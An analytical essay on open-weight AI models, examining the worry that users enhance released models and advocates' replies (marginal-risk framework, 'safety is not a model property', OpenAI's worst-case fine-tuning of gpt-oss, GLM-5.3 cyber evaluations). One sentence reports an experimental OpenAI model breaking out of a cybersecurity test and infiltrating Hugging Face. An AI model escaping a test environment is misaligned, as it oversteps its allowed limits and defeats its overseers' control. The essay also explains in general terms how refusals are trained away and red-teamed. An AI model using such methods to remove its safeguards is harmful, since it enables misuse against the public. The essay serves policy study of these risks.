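# How open-weight advocates answer the worry that users will enhance released models

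## What users can do to a released model, and why it worries people

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Amazon and the Chinese company Z.ai all publish such models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on computers they control and sell access. People in AI policy have long disagreed about whether developers should publish powerful models at all. Much of the dispute concerns how users might change a model after downloading it.

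A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts the text that comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions improve. The developer ends up with a set of files containing the weights, and anyone who has those files and powerful enough computers can run the model themselves. Users of a closed model don't receive the files, so they can only send requests to the developer's service or a licensed host and get back answers.

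Meta and many others loosely call downloadable models "open source". According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report sympathetic to open-source AI, none of sixteen notable open releases includes the description of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. It works the same way as the original training but needs far less data and computing, so a small team can often do it. Developers fine-tune their own models before release, which is one way they teach a model to refuse requests for help with crimes. These refusals depend on the model's weights, so someone who can change the weights can change the refusals too.

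### Two kinds of enhancement

Critics of open release worry about enhancement, meaning any change users make to a released model that lets it do more harm. The term covers two rather different kinds of change.

One is removing safeguards. Some safeguards are in the model, like the refusals just described. Others surround it: filters on what goes in and comes out, staff who watch for abuse, bans on accounts. The surrounding ones stay behind with the developer when the weights go out, and users can often undo the ones inside. People have innocent reasons to want this. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, mention researchers who simulate human behaviour, toxic speech included, and who need a model without safety filters because a filtered one would suppress the very thing they study. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose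 model on which others build.)

Users can also add capability to a released model. They can train it on specialist data, as developers do to improve a general model in a language it handles badly. Without changing the weights, they can connect the model to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. They can also wrap it in agent software, often called a harness, which feeds the model its own results and lets it work through a long task unattended. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student interviewed in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), thinks much of the danger lies in this surrounding software. Users can also use more computing power on each task.

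A test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of how the last two work. In the test, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could read and write up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and AISI plotted its progress against the number used. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, which cost an estimated $46 for a full run, kept pace with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. If the problem was planning, a better harness might help the same model get further without retraining.

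Removing safeguards lets a user do what the model could already do, and a developer can estimate that before release by testing a version that does not refuse. Adding capability makes the model able to do more, and how much more depends on the data, tools and money that other people bring, perhaps years later. A developer cannot test a model with agent software that nobody has written yet. Some changes may do both at once, such as retraining a model on examples of cyberattacks. Still, a reply that answers the worry about one kind of enhancement may not answer the worry about the other.

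### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and his co-authors list five properties that set open models apart from closed ones. Each feeds the worry at a different point.

Broader access means that the developer does not choose who gets the model. A licence may set a minimum age or forbid certain uses, but the developer can hardly enforce these terms. Kapoor and colleagues point to LLaMA 1, which Meta meant for researchers in 2023 but which soon leaked to the public. People whom a developer would have turned away might therefore enhance a model. Most of them cannot do much, because it still takes skill and computing power, but if one of them succeeds and shares the result, the rest can download it.

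Users who have a model's weights can fine-tune it, shrink it to fit cheaper machines or prune parts of it. According to the paper, they can also train away the developer's safety work. The same freedom to customize lets a hospital or a bank adapt a model to its own records.

People can run a released model locally, on their own hardware. This lets a hospital keep patients' data in the building, but it also lets an attacker keep their activity private. The hardware can be ordinary. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year.

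Developers also can't withdraw access to a model after releasing its weights. A developer that discovers a danger can ask websites to stop offering the weights, and they may agree, but people who have already downloaded copies can keep them and pass them on directly. Users can also enhance those copies later, using methods that didn't exist when the model was released.

Finally, weak monitoring means the developer does not ordinarily see what users do. If someone enhances a model on a private computer and uses it for fraud, the developer may never learn of it, and so cannot use it to correct its estimate of the risk. Many people run open models through commercial hosts, who know which model they are serving. Developers could arrange some monitoring with these hosts, but anyone with something to hide can avoid them.

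### The worry as an argument

Put together, these points make an argument in four steps.

1. Tests before release measure the model as its developer ships it.
2. After release, users can change the model, by removing its safeguards or by adding capability.
3. The developer cannot undo the release.
4. So a pass before release does not put a limit on the harm that people may later do with the model.

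An argument from step 4 to a restriction on release needs further premises about how much harm is likely, compared with what, and whether holding the model back would prevent it. It does not follow from step 4 alone that great harm will come, or that nobody should release anything.

The third step is hard to dispute. The first describes a habit that developers can change, since a company can enhance its own model and then test it. That would do much to address the removal of safeguards, but less to address added capability, because the tester has to guess what enhancements others will think of. Even government testers do not always try to get the best performance from a model. AISI says its results probably slightly understate what open models can do at their best, because its staff made no special effort to draw out better performance.

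The argument also applies in part to closed models. Some developers let customers fine-tune them (OpenAI was already allowing this for GPT-3.5 in January 2024), and Kapoor and colleagues note that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards there too. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have everything that a user of an open model has, and the developer could not recall the copy. In ordinary use, however, customers can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for abuse, repair safeguards that fail and cut customers off.

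Closed developers do not always use that control well, and their safeguards can hinder the victim of an attack. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hall recounts that when Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

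### How capable the downloadable models are

Enhancement is a bigger concern because open models are months behind closed ones, not years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open models on December 3, 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched their scores on a common index. A closed model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the strongest open one, 93 days earlier. One had matched Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open model, 177 days earlier.

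Other measurements of the lag are similar. Epoch AI put the average at four months in May 2026, after estimating about three in October 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was about level overall with a closed model released six months earlier. For hacking ability, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch's Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using the newer GLM-5.3.

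These figures may somewhat understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible reason for the difference is that developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with models they had not released. The scores may also understate what open models can eventually do, because they generally describe models as released, before users have had months to improve them. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar ability circulates without the same safeguards.

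Removing safeguards is already routine. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), so a person who wants a model without refusals no longer needs the skill to make one. The figure counts uploads, so many entries may be variants of the same few originals, and it doesn't show how many people use them or what for. The site's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in early October it took down one that its maker had advertised for offensive cyberattacks, but similar ones remained. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely makes a model answer whatever it is asked.

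### Who answers the worry

The people who answer these worries have different interests. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reports that Meta has long favoured open release and has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have not taken the same approach. A developer in that position gains commercially if good models become cheap and common, whatever the merits of its arguments. Nvidia sells the chips on which most developers train and run their models, so it benefits when many organisations run models of their own. Its purchase of Hugging Face also gives it a direct interest in the main place where organisations find those models.

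The academics are a different case. Kapoor took his doctorate at Princeton in July 2026 and helped found a research non-profit. He also co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and "AI as Normal Technology", whose titles suggest he is skeptical of the more dramatic forecasts. The 2024 paper has 25 authors, most of them at universities and non-profits, though one worked at Meta and another at Hugging Face. It does not defend every release. Its main finding about risk is that existing research was insufficient to show how much danger open models add for most kinds of misuse, and it calls for better studies. This finding weakens confident claims of safety as much as confident claims of danger.

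Open-weight advocates offer three answers. Kapoor and his co-authors argue for measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search, and they supply a six-step framework for doing so. In the essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an output does harm depends on context the model does not have. They conclude that no test of a model alone could limit later misuse, and that protection has to come mainly from outside the model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds that spreading advanced AI widely is safer than leaving it under the control of a few companies or governments.

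## The marginal-risk framework: comparing a release with what already exists

Someone who removes a language model's refusals may be able to get information about dangerous pathogens from it. Whether the model's release increased the danger depends on what that person could have found without it. Kapoor and colleagues base their reply to critics on this comparison. If the same facts are on Wikipedia, the release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already existed, is close to zero.

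Kapoor and his co-authors can accept the critics' whole argument about enhancement and still ask how much harm enhancement adds. Many of them favored openness. They included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, two people from EleutherAI (a non-profit that publishes open models), and one each from GitHub and the Open Source Initiative.

### The six steps

The framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security, and an assessor applies it to one kind of misuse at a time. The assessor first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, since a lone hacker works differently from a state. The assessor then considers the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already happens without open models, and the existing defences against it, which may be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like the laws against distributing child abuse imagery.

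The assessor considers the evidence of marginal risk only in the fourth step. An open model that writes scam emails adds little risk if email filters catch scams whoever wrote them. The assessor can also compare open release with a closed release of the same model, but should not assume that the closed version would be safe, because people get round the safeguards of closed models too.

The fifth step is to estimate how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps using the same models. The sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run. Harm that people have already done with an enhanced model is evidence for step four, but an enhancement that nobody has made yet can appear only as an assumption in step six.

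Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly associated with open models, on how fully they covered the six steps. They judged six of the studies incomplete. In one of these, Gopal and colleagues (2023) asked whether open weights would put pandemic pathogens within many people's reach. Participants posing as attackers questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one of them retrained to stop refusing requests. The retrained version gave some participants most of the key information they sought. Kapoor and colleagues scored the study as follows.

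| Step | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Full | Clear account of untrained people obtaining and creating a pandemic pathogen |
| Existing risk | None | No analysis of what such people could do without a model |
| Existing defences | Partial | Some obstacles discussed, such as how many researchers have the skills; nothing on controls over materials or DNA synthesis machines |
| Evidence of marginal risk | None | No comparison with information on the internet; no evidence that closed models' safeguards would hold |
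| Ease of defence | None | Proposals for legal liability and insurance, without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | None | No discussion of how better models, or information already online, might change the result |

The study's most serious weakness is that it did not compare the model with the internet. It showed that removing safeguards changes what a model will tell people, but not that those people learned more than a search engine would have told them. According to Kapoor and colleagues, two studies from early 2024 did make that comparison and found no significant advantage from the language models of the time. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

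An incomplete score does not mean that a study is wrong, as "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" repeatedly states. The paper claims only that the incomplete studies, on their own, do not show that open models increase the risk to society. Six of the seven studies were scored as incomplete, but this is not a failure rate for the whole literature, because the paper picked one study per kind of misuse and did not require that it set out to compare open models with anything. The one study scored as complete, by Thiel and colleagues, dealt with computer-generated child sexual abuse material, a harm against which existing defences may prove inadequate, according to the paper.

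### Two cases with opposite results

The paper also works through two cases of its own. One is the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker in. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. Defenders use the same tools, pay outsiders to report flaws, and arrange their systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.

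Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to find vulnerabilities. They doubted that a closed model would be much safer, because honest programmers also look for flaws in code, and a developer monitoring requests would struggle to tell them from attackers. When they gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT and Llama 2, both found the flaw. They concluded that the marginal risk was low, provided that defenders kept better access to the best tools than attackers and invested in using them, and that better models did not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

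The other case was non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people made or altered without their consent. Such imagery is older than open AI models. People made it with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used cruder software to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The paper still found that open models add a considerable marginal risk, because of fine-tuning. A skilled user can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the result, which people with no skill can then use. Closed developers can enforce rules against such images, but users of Stable Diffusion, an open image model released in August 2022, easily got round its filters.

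In this case, users enhance the model in both ways, by removing its filters and by training it to generate a face it could not generate before. Defence is hard because the models run on a phone or a laptop. The paper therefore recommends acting against the people who distribute the specially tuned models and the images. An advocate of open release who adopts the framework has to accept this result as well as the more favourable one about software flaws.

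The difference is partly that making the image already harms the victim, and little prevents someone from making it. An attacker who has found a software flaw still has to turn it into a working attack, reach a target and avoid getting caught. Defenders have a chance to stop the attacker at each of those stages, at least as long as models cannot carry them out too.

### The cyber case in 2026

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched in August 2026, can do some cybersecurity tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, then released them under the permissive MIT licence. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and developers of open-source software, not only to a few closed-model companies.

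Most of the argument since has been about how GLM-5.3 compares with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders since April because it could build exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a gap that could easily be chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak and concluded that its release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. On September 17, CAISI had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

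Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and would gain if customers or governments came to distrust open ones. They also wrote that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities, which does not help Anthropic's case. Results from tests of whole attacks are less dramatic than the exploit counts. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

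This is a different threat from the one Kapoor and his co-authors assessed, which was finding flaws. ExploitBench, a test on which Z.ai published GLM-5.3's score, measures whether a model can build an attack from a flaw it already has. Kapoor and his co-authors complained in 2024 that people lump different cyber threats together, so their own low rating should not carry over to exploit building, even if it was right at the time.

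How much the release added depends more on the baseline than on any of these scores. GLM-5.3 adds almost no ability compared with Mythos Preview, but ordinary criminals had no access to Mythos Preview. It adds a great deal compared with its own predecessor. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to a report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

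GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI, may be the most useful comparison. Epoch AI reports an argument that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. If so, attackers could already buy much of the ability from OpenAI, which could monitor their use, and GLM-5.3 mostly added privacy. That privacy may help them considerably. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that agents working in private could help it with many tasks at once. Better safeguards from Z.ai would not have removed this advantage because, as CAISI noted of GLM-5.2, people who host an open model themselves can get around even robust safeguards.

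### What a quiet month was worth

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and defends open models, responded to the alarm on October 6 in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that events were proving the critics' prediction wrong, since the weights had been public for over a month and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also said that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks than before but no sudden change in kind.

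Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". A quiet month is some evidence against that prediction, because a disaster would be visible whoever was behind it. But it is very little evidence against the weaker claim that GLM-5.3 helps many criminals do somewhat more damage, since break-ins often come to light months later and someone running the model on their own machines leaves no record with the developer.

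The quiet ended later in October, when a series of critical flaws emerged in widely used software, including one in the programming language PHP known as PHP2Shell. A suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed. In his second piece, on October 30, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view, "but I'm nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" undersells what is coming for anyone who had not expected a period of turbulence. He also pointed to an experiment in which Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page, which Lambert saw as an example of how many conditions must be met before a flaw does harm.

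None of this shows what the open model contributed. The researchers who reported the PHP flaws had been using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), so at least that part of the October wave came from closed AI. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen breaches and outages from the following weeks and does not name an AI model as the means of any.

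The assumptions of 2024 have held up only in part. Some defenders still get better tools first. An open model of similar strength to Mythos Preview arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by then Anthropic's partners had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project had no such head start. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of tools that attackers can use, and for that volunteer the argument is fair.

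Defenders are also investing, but with difficulty. Lambert cites a newspaper report that the people who respond to cyberattacks are under strain. He takes this as a sign that the system is working, but it could equally mean that the system is nearing its limit. It is still unclear whether the balance between attack and defence will hold. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, calls the advantage "not predetermined" and expects it to vary from tool to tool. The low rating of 2024 has therefore lost much of its support, but the evidence for a high rating still comes mostly from laboratories.

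### Who has to prove it

Kapoor and colleagues leave most of the burden of proof with people who want restrictions. They want policymakers to consider further intervention if research reduces the uncertainty and shows a significant marginal risk. Even then, their example of an intervention is strengthening the systems that attackers target, not limiting release.

For most products, it is sensible to wait for evidence of harm before imposing restrictions, because a regulator who waits too long can order a recall. Nobody can recall weights, or the enhancements that people have made to them by the time the evidence is good enough. But requiring developers to prove that nobody will ever turn their models into something dangerous would be unworkable, because no developer can prove this and the rule would stop harmless releases too. It seems more reasonable to let the burden of proof shift with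 what a model can do in tests. A lack of evidence about marginal harm was fairly reassuring for Llama 2, but it is less so for a model that builds a working exploit in one attempt out of eight.

The US government also considered marginal risk in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act on it. The NTIA thought that considering marginal risk would help avoid treating open models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that releasing an unsafe model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems already exist.

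### A baseline that moves

The framework's most serious weakness is that it can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers release models one after another, and each release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. But the increases compound, so after the tenth release the risk is about 63% higher than before the first (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

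Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, scored above GLM-5.2 on the same preliminary cyber tests by CAISI and its British counterpart. The developer of a later open model could compare its release with Kimi K3 instead of GLM-5.2 and report a smaller increase in risk, even though its model was no safer.

Kapoor and colleagues avoid part of this objection. They define existing risk and existing defences as those "absent open foundation models", so an assessor who applies these definitions strictly compares each release with a world that has no open models, and counts all ten increases. But they also allow comparison with closed models and pre-existing technology, and closed models improve every few months, so this baseline keeps rising. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a joint warning in June by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence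 alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking AI out of the wrong hands. If the agencies are right, one more release adds little risk, but that may be partly because of the combined effect of earlier releases that each added little.

A developer deciding whether to release one model controls only the risk that model adds, so it can reasonably focus on that marginal risk. A government writing a rule for every developer is deciding about the whole series of releases and needs the total added risk, measured from a fixed date. Problems arise when people use the marginal risk of one model to judge a rule that covers all of them.

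The paper does not present the framework as a complete guide to release decisions. The framework includes no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of release, or to count what people lose when a developer holds a model back. It also cannot create the cooperation that some defences need, such as between developers of image models and the platforms where the images spread. The paper sets aside scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control, and it says that the framework does not account for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody yet understands.

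This limit applies mostly to enhancements that add capability. An assessor can already compare what people achieve using a model that no longer refuses with what they achieve using a search engine, but cannot make that comparison for enhancements that don't exist yet.

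## The argument that safety is not a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that tests of a model reveal little about the harm people will do by misusing it. They consider a model with every safeguard intact and conclude that criminals could still use it. Anyone who measures marginal risk, by contrast, assumes that such tests reveal a good deal about the harm people will do with the model.

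Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone a pretext for clicking a link or opening an attachment, such as an urgent deadline on a project the recipient is working on. Nothing in that text is malicious. The damage comes from the web page or attachment, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, which would also block marketing departments and everyone else who uses it for email. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, using public information to tailor them to a particular person.

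Their general argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on how and where someone uses it.
2. The model lacks that information, and an attacker can withhold it.
3. So no amount of training will make a model reliably refuse harmful uses while accepting harmless ones.
4. So the main defences against misuse have to be somewhere other than the model.

Their two other examples are bioterrorism and disinformation. Information on how to create pathogens is already online, and the hard parts for a terrorist are getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result. AI might help with that work, but most of the terrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. On disinformation, they cite research which found that true but misleading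 information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a strictly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading part afterwards.

The second premise is weaker now than it was in 2024. A chatbot asked to write one email has only that request as context, but an agent that scans a network, writes an exploit and copies out the files has most of the attack in its context. The attacker can split the work into innocent-looking pieces, but must then do the planning that the agent would otherwise have done. Even an agent with the whole attack in its context usually can't tell whether the network's owner hired the user to test it, because companies pay for such tests and the technical steps can be identical.

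### Exceptions, and an advantage of closed models

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. They think developers should train models to refuse to produce content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as well, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person depicted consented. Many developers instead make their models refuse all nudity, which is a much smaller loss to users than refusing to write any emails would be. Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers can try to enforce such a rule in the model, "at least for closed models".

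They also concede that developers of closed models can monitor use. Detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than refusing it on the spot, because an investigator can review hundreds of requests from one account together and may be able to match them to an attack that has since happened. The threat of suspension or prosecution might also deter misuse. In 2024 they saw little reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed little about it.

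This concession weakens the case for open release more than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They reason that if safety lies mostly outside the model, open and closed release might not differ much in their effect on safety. That follows only if both kinds of release have the same outside defences. Both have email filters and controls on laboratory supplies. But monitoring, account bans and customer vetting are also outside the model, and a developer largely loses them when it publishes the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse, but a criminal can run an open model on a private computer without a host.

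### The four recommendations

The first recommendation is to put the main defences where attackers use a model's outputs. For phishing, that means email scanners and blocklists of dangerous web addresses, which defenders have been improving for a couple of decades. The second is to assess marginal risk with the framework that Kapoor and his co-authors had just published.

The third concerns red teaming, testing a model by trying to make it cause or assist harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is pointless to ask whether a model can be misused, because it always can be. They want testers to find out what new abilities attackers have gained, such as automating an entire attack from scanning social media to hiding the traces, so that defenders have time to prepare.

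They also recommend that outsiders lead this work, because developers have the wrong incentives. A developer that finds its model giving dangerous answers can retrain it and avoid bad press. But if it builds a powerful hacking system around the model, it learns of a danger that retraining cannot remove, and must then admit that it knew of the danger when it released the model, so it would rather not find out. The authors are also wary of some outsiders, noting that until recently much of the evidence on biological risk had come from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations.

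They admit that defences outside the model place a large burden on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral duty to carry some of that burden, but no legal tool exists to make them do so.

### What follows for enhancement

If a phisher can get what they need from a model that still refuses bad requests, a version without refusals adds little. To that extent, the essay answers the worry about removing safeguards. Its argument works less well for requests that reveal their purpose, because refusals at least force the attacker to disguise them. Narayanan and Kapoor later granted that training a model to refuse can slow down casual attackers. Those attackers are also the people most likely to benefit when someone else removes a model's refusals and posts it for download.

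The argument does much less to answer the worry about added capability, because it concerns whether a model can tell good uses from bad ones, not what the model is able to do. A model that cannot build an exploit will not build one in any context, but the essay's own reasoning implies that once somebody has trained it to build one, refusals won't reliably keep the new ability from criminals. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, wants American laboratories to release open models more aggressively, yet accepts that attackers can make such models more useful to them than closed ones by removing the safety training and training the models for attacks.

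A stronger version of the argument covers capability. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), published on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, rejects the idea of making models unable to hack or create bioweapons, and compares the problem to teaching doctors how to treat poisonings. If useful and harmful knowledge are that hard to separate, developers cannot remove the harmful knowledge without losing useful knowledge too. That would be a reason to expect capable models to stay dangerous, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should publish them.

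The essay does offer early warning and downstream defence against capabilities that users add, but the warning will come late if testers examine only the model as released.

### O'Keefe's reply

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe answered the essay with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thinks the essay makes a number of important points and some incorrect ones. His main objection is that developers can intervene in the model, in the system built around it, or in the setting where people use it. The best place to intervene varies from case to case and takes skill to judge, so he finds blanket statements that exclude one of them unhelpful.

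This counts against the essay's title and its opening claim that safety questions about models alone make sense only in a few exceptional cases. It counts less against the rest, where Narayanan and Kapoor say that red teaming and alignment are useful and that defences belong "primarily" elsewhere. It doesn't affect the phishing example, because good model-level measures for other problems don't help a model recognise a phishing email.

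O'Keefe's point is strongest for measures that do not depend on the model judging anyone's intentions, such as filtering the training data and testing the model's capabilities before release. With an open model, however, the developer also needs to know how much these measures still achieve after users have modified it.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025, it tried to estimate the risks of modified versions. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticized developers of recent open models for testing only the version they released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise states that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of feasible modifications.

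The team tested both kinds of enhancement by training the model first to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking, with access to tools. They assumed an attacker who had real expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with three open Chinese models. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its threshold for serious danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats.

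Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. Its biology scores rose substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and could browse the web. Even so, it scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and beat the open model DeepSeek R1 by three to five points. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered.

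In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference. The enhanced model still performed worse than o3, and in simulated networks every model, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and the company released it.

The study gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. The original gpt-oss never refused anything in the hacking tests, and it refused often in only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, so in most of the tests there was hardly a safeguard to remove. This is partly because the testers chose mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. In the exception, a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused, and the retrained one beat the human experts. The refusals clearly blocked some capability, though the score doesn't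 show whether an attacker could have found the same answers online.

OpenAI also did roughly what the essay said developers have reason to avoid, and published the result. That is one good counterexample, but the result was welcome and helped justify the release. Narayanan and Kapoor also overlooked that a developer that finds a danger in time can decide not to publish the weights. This makes the test worth running, but it also means a bad result could stop the release, so developers still have an incentive to test gently. Wallace and colleagues admit that their agent software was basic and that their training data was fairly small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. These may well be the ordinary limits of a first attempt, though a developer hoping for a low score would have chosen the same ones.

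Another limitation has the opposite effect. The team did not enhance the rival open models, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

### How long the estimate lasts

OpenAI estimated what an attacker could do with the methods of 2025. Most of the model's hacking failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and sticking with promising approaches. Better agent software might fix some of these, but none of the few methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. A well-funded attacker might accept that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

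Training methods improve too. In early 2025 researchers showed that training on about a thousand worked examples could teach an existing model to reason at length before answering, which made it much better at difficult problems. Anyone testing an open model in mid-2024 could not have tried this technique.

For gpt-oss, this mattered less than the arrival of better open models. An attacker in late 2026 would more likely start from something like GLM-5.3, which OpenAI's estimate does not cover. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that small additions could build up to High over many releases, so developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

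### From the essay to "AI as Normal Technology"

Wallace and colleagues suggested keeping future releases safe by developing ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, and by investing more broadly in society's defences. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the defences but had already objected to restrictions on tuning. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they group curbs on fine-tuning with bans on open weights as attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. They think such limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread. They also expect the limits to make society more fragile, because many products would depend on a few models and share their flaws, and defenders would lose tools that determined attackers can build for themselves.

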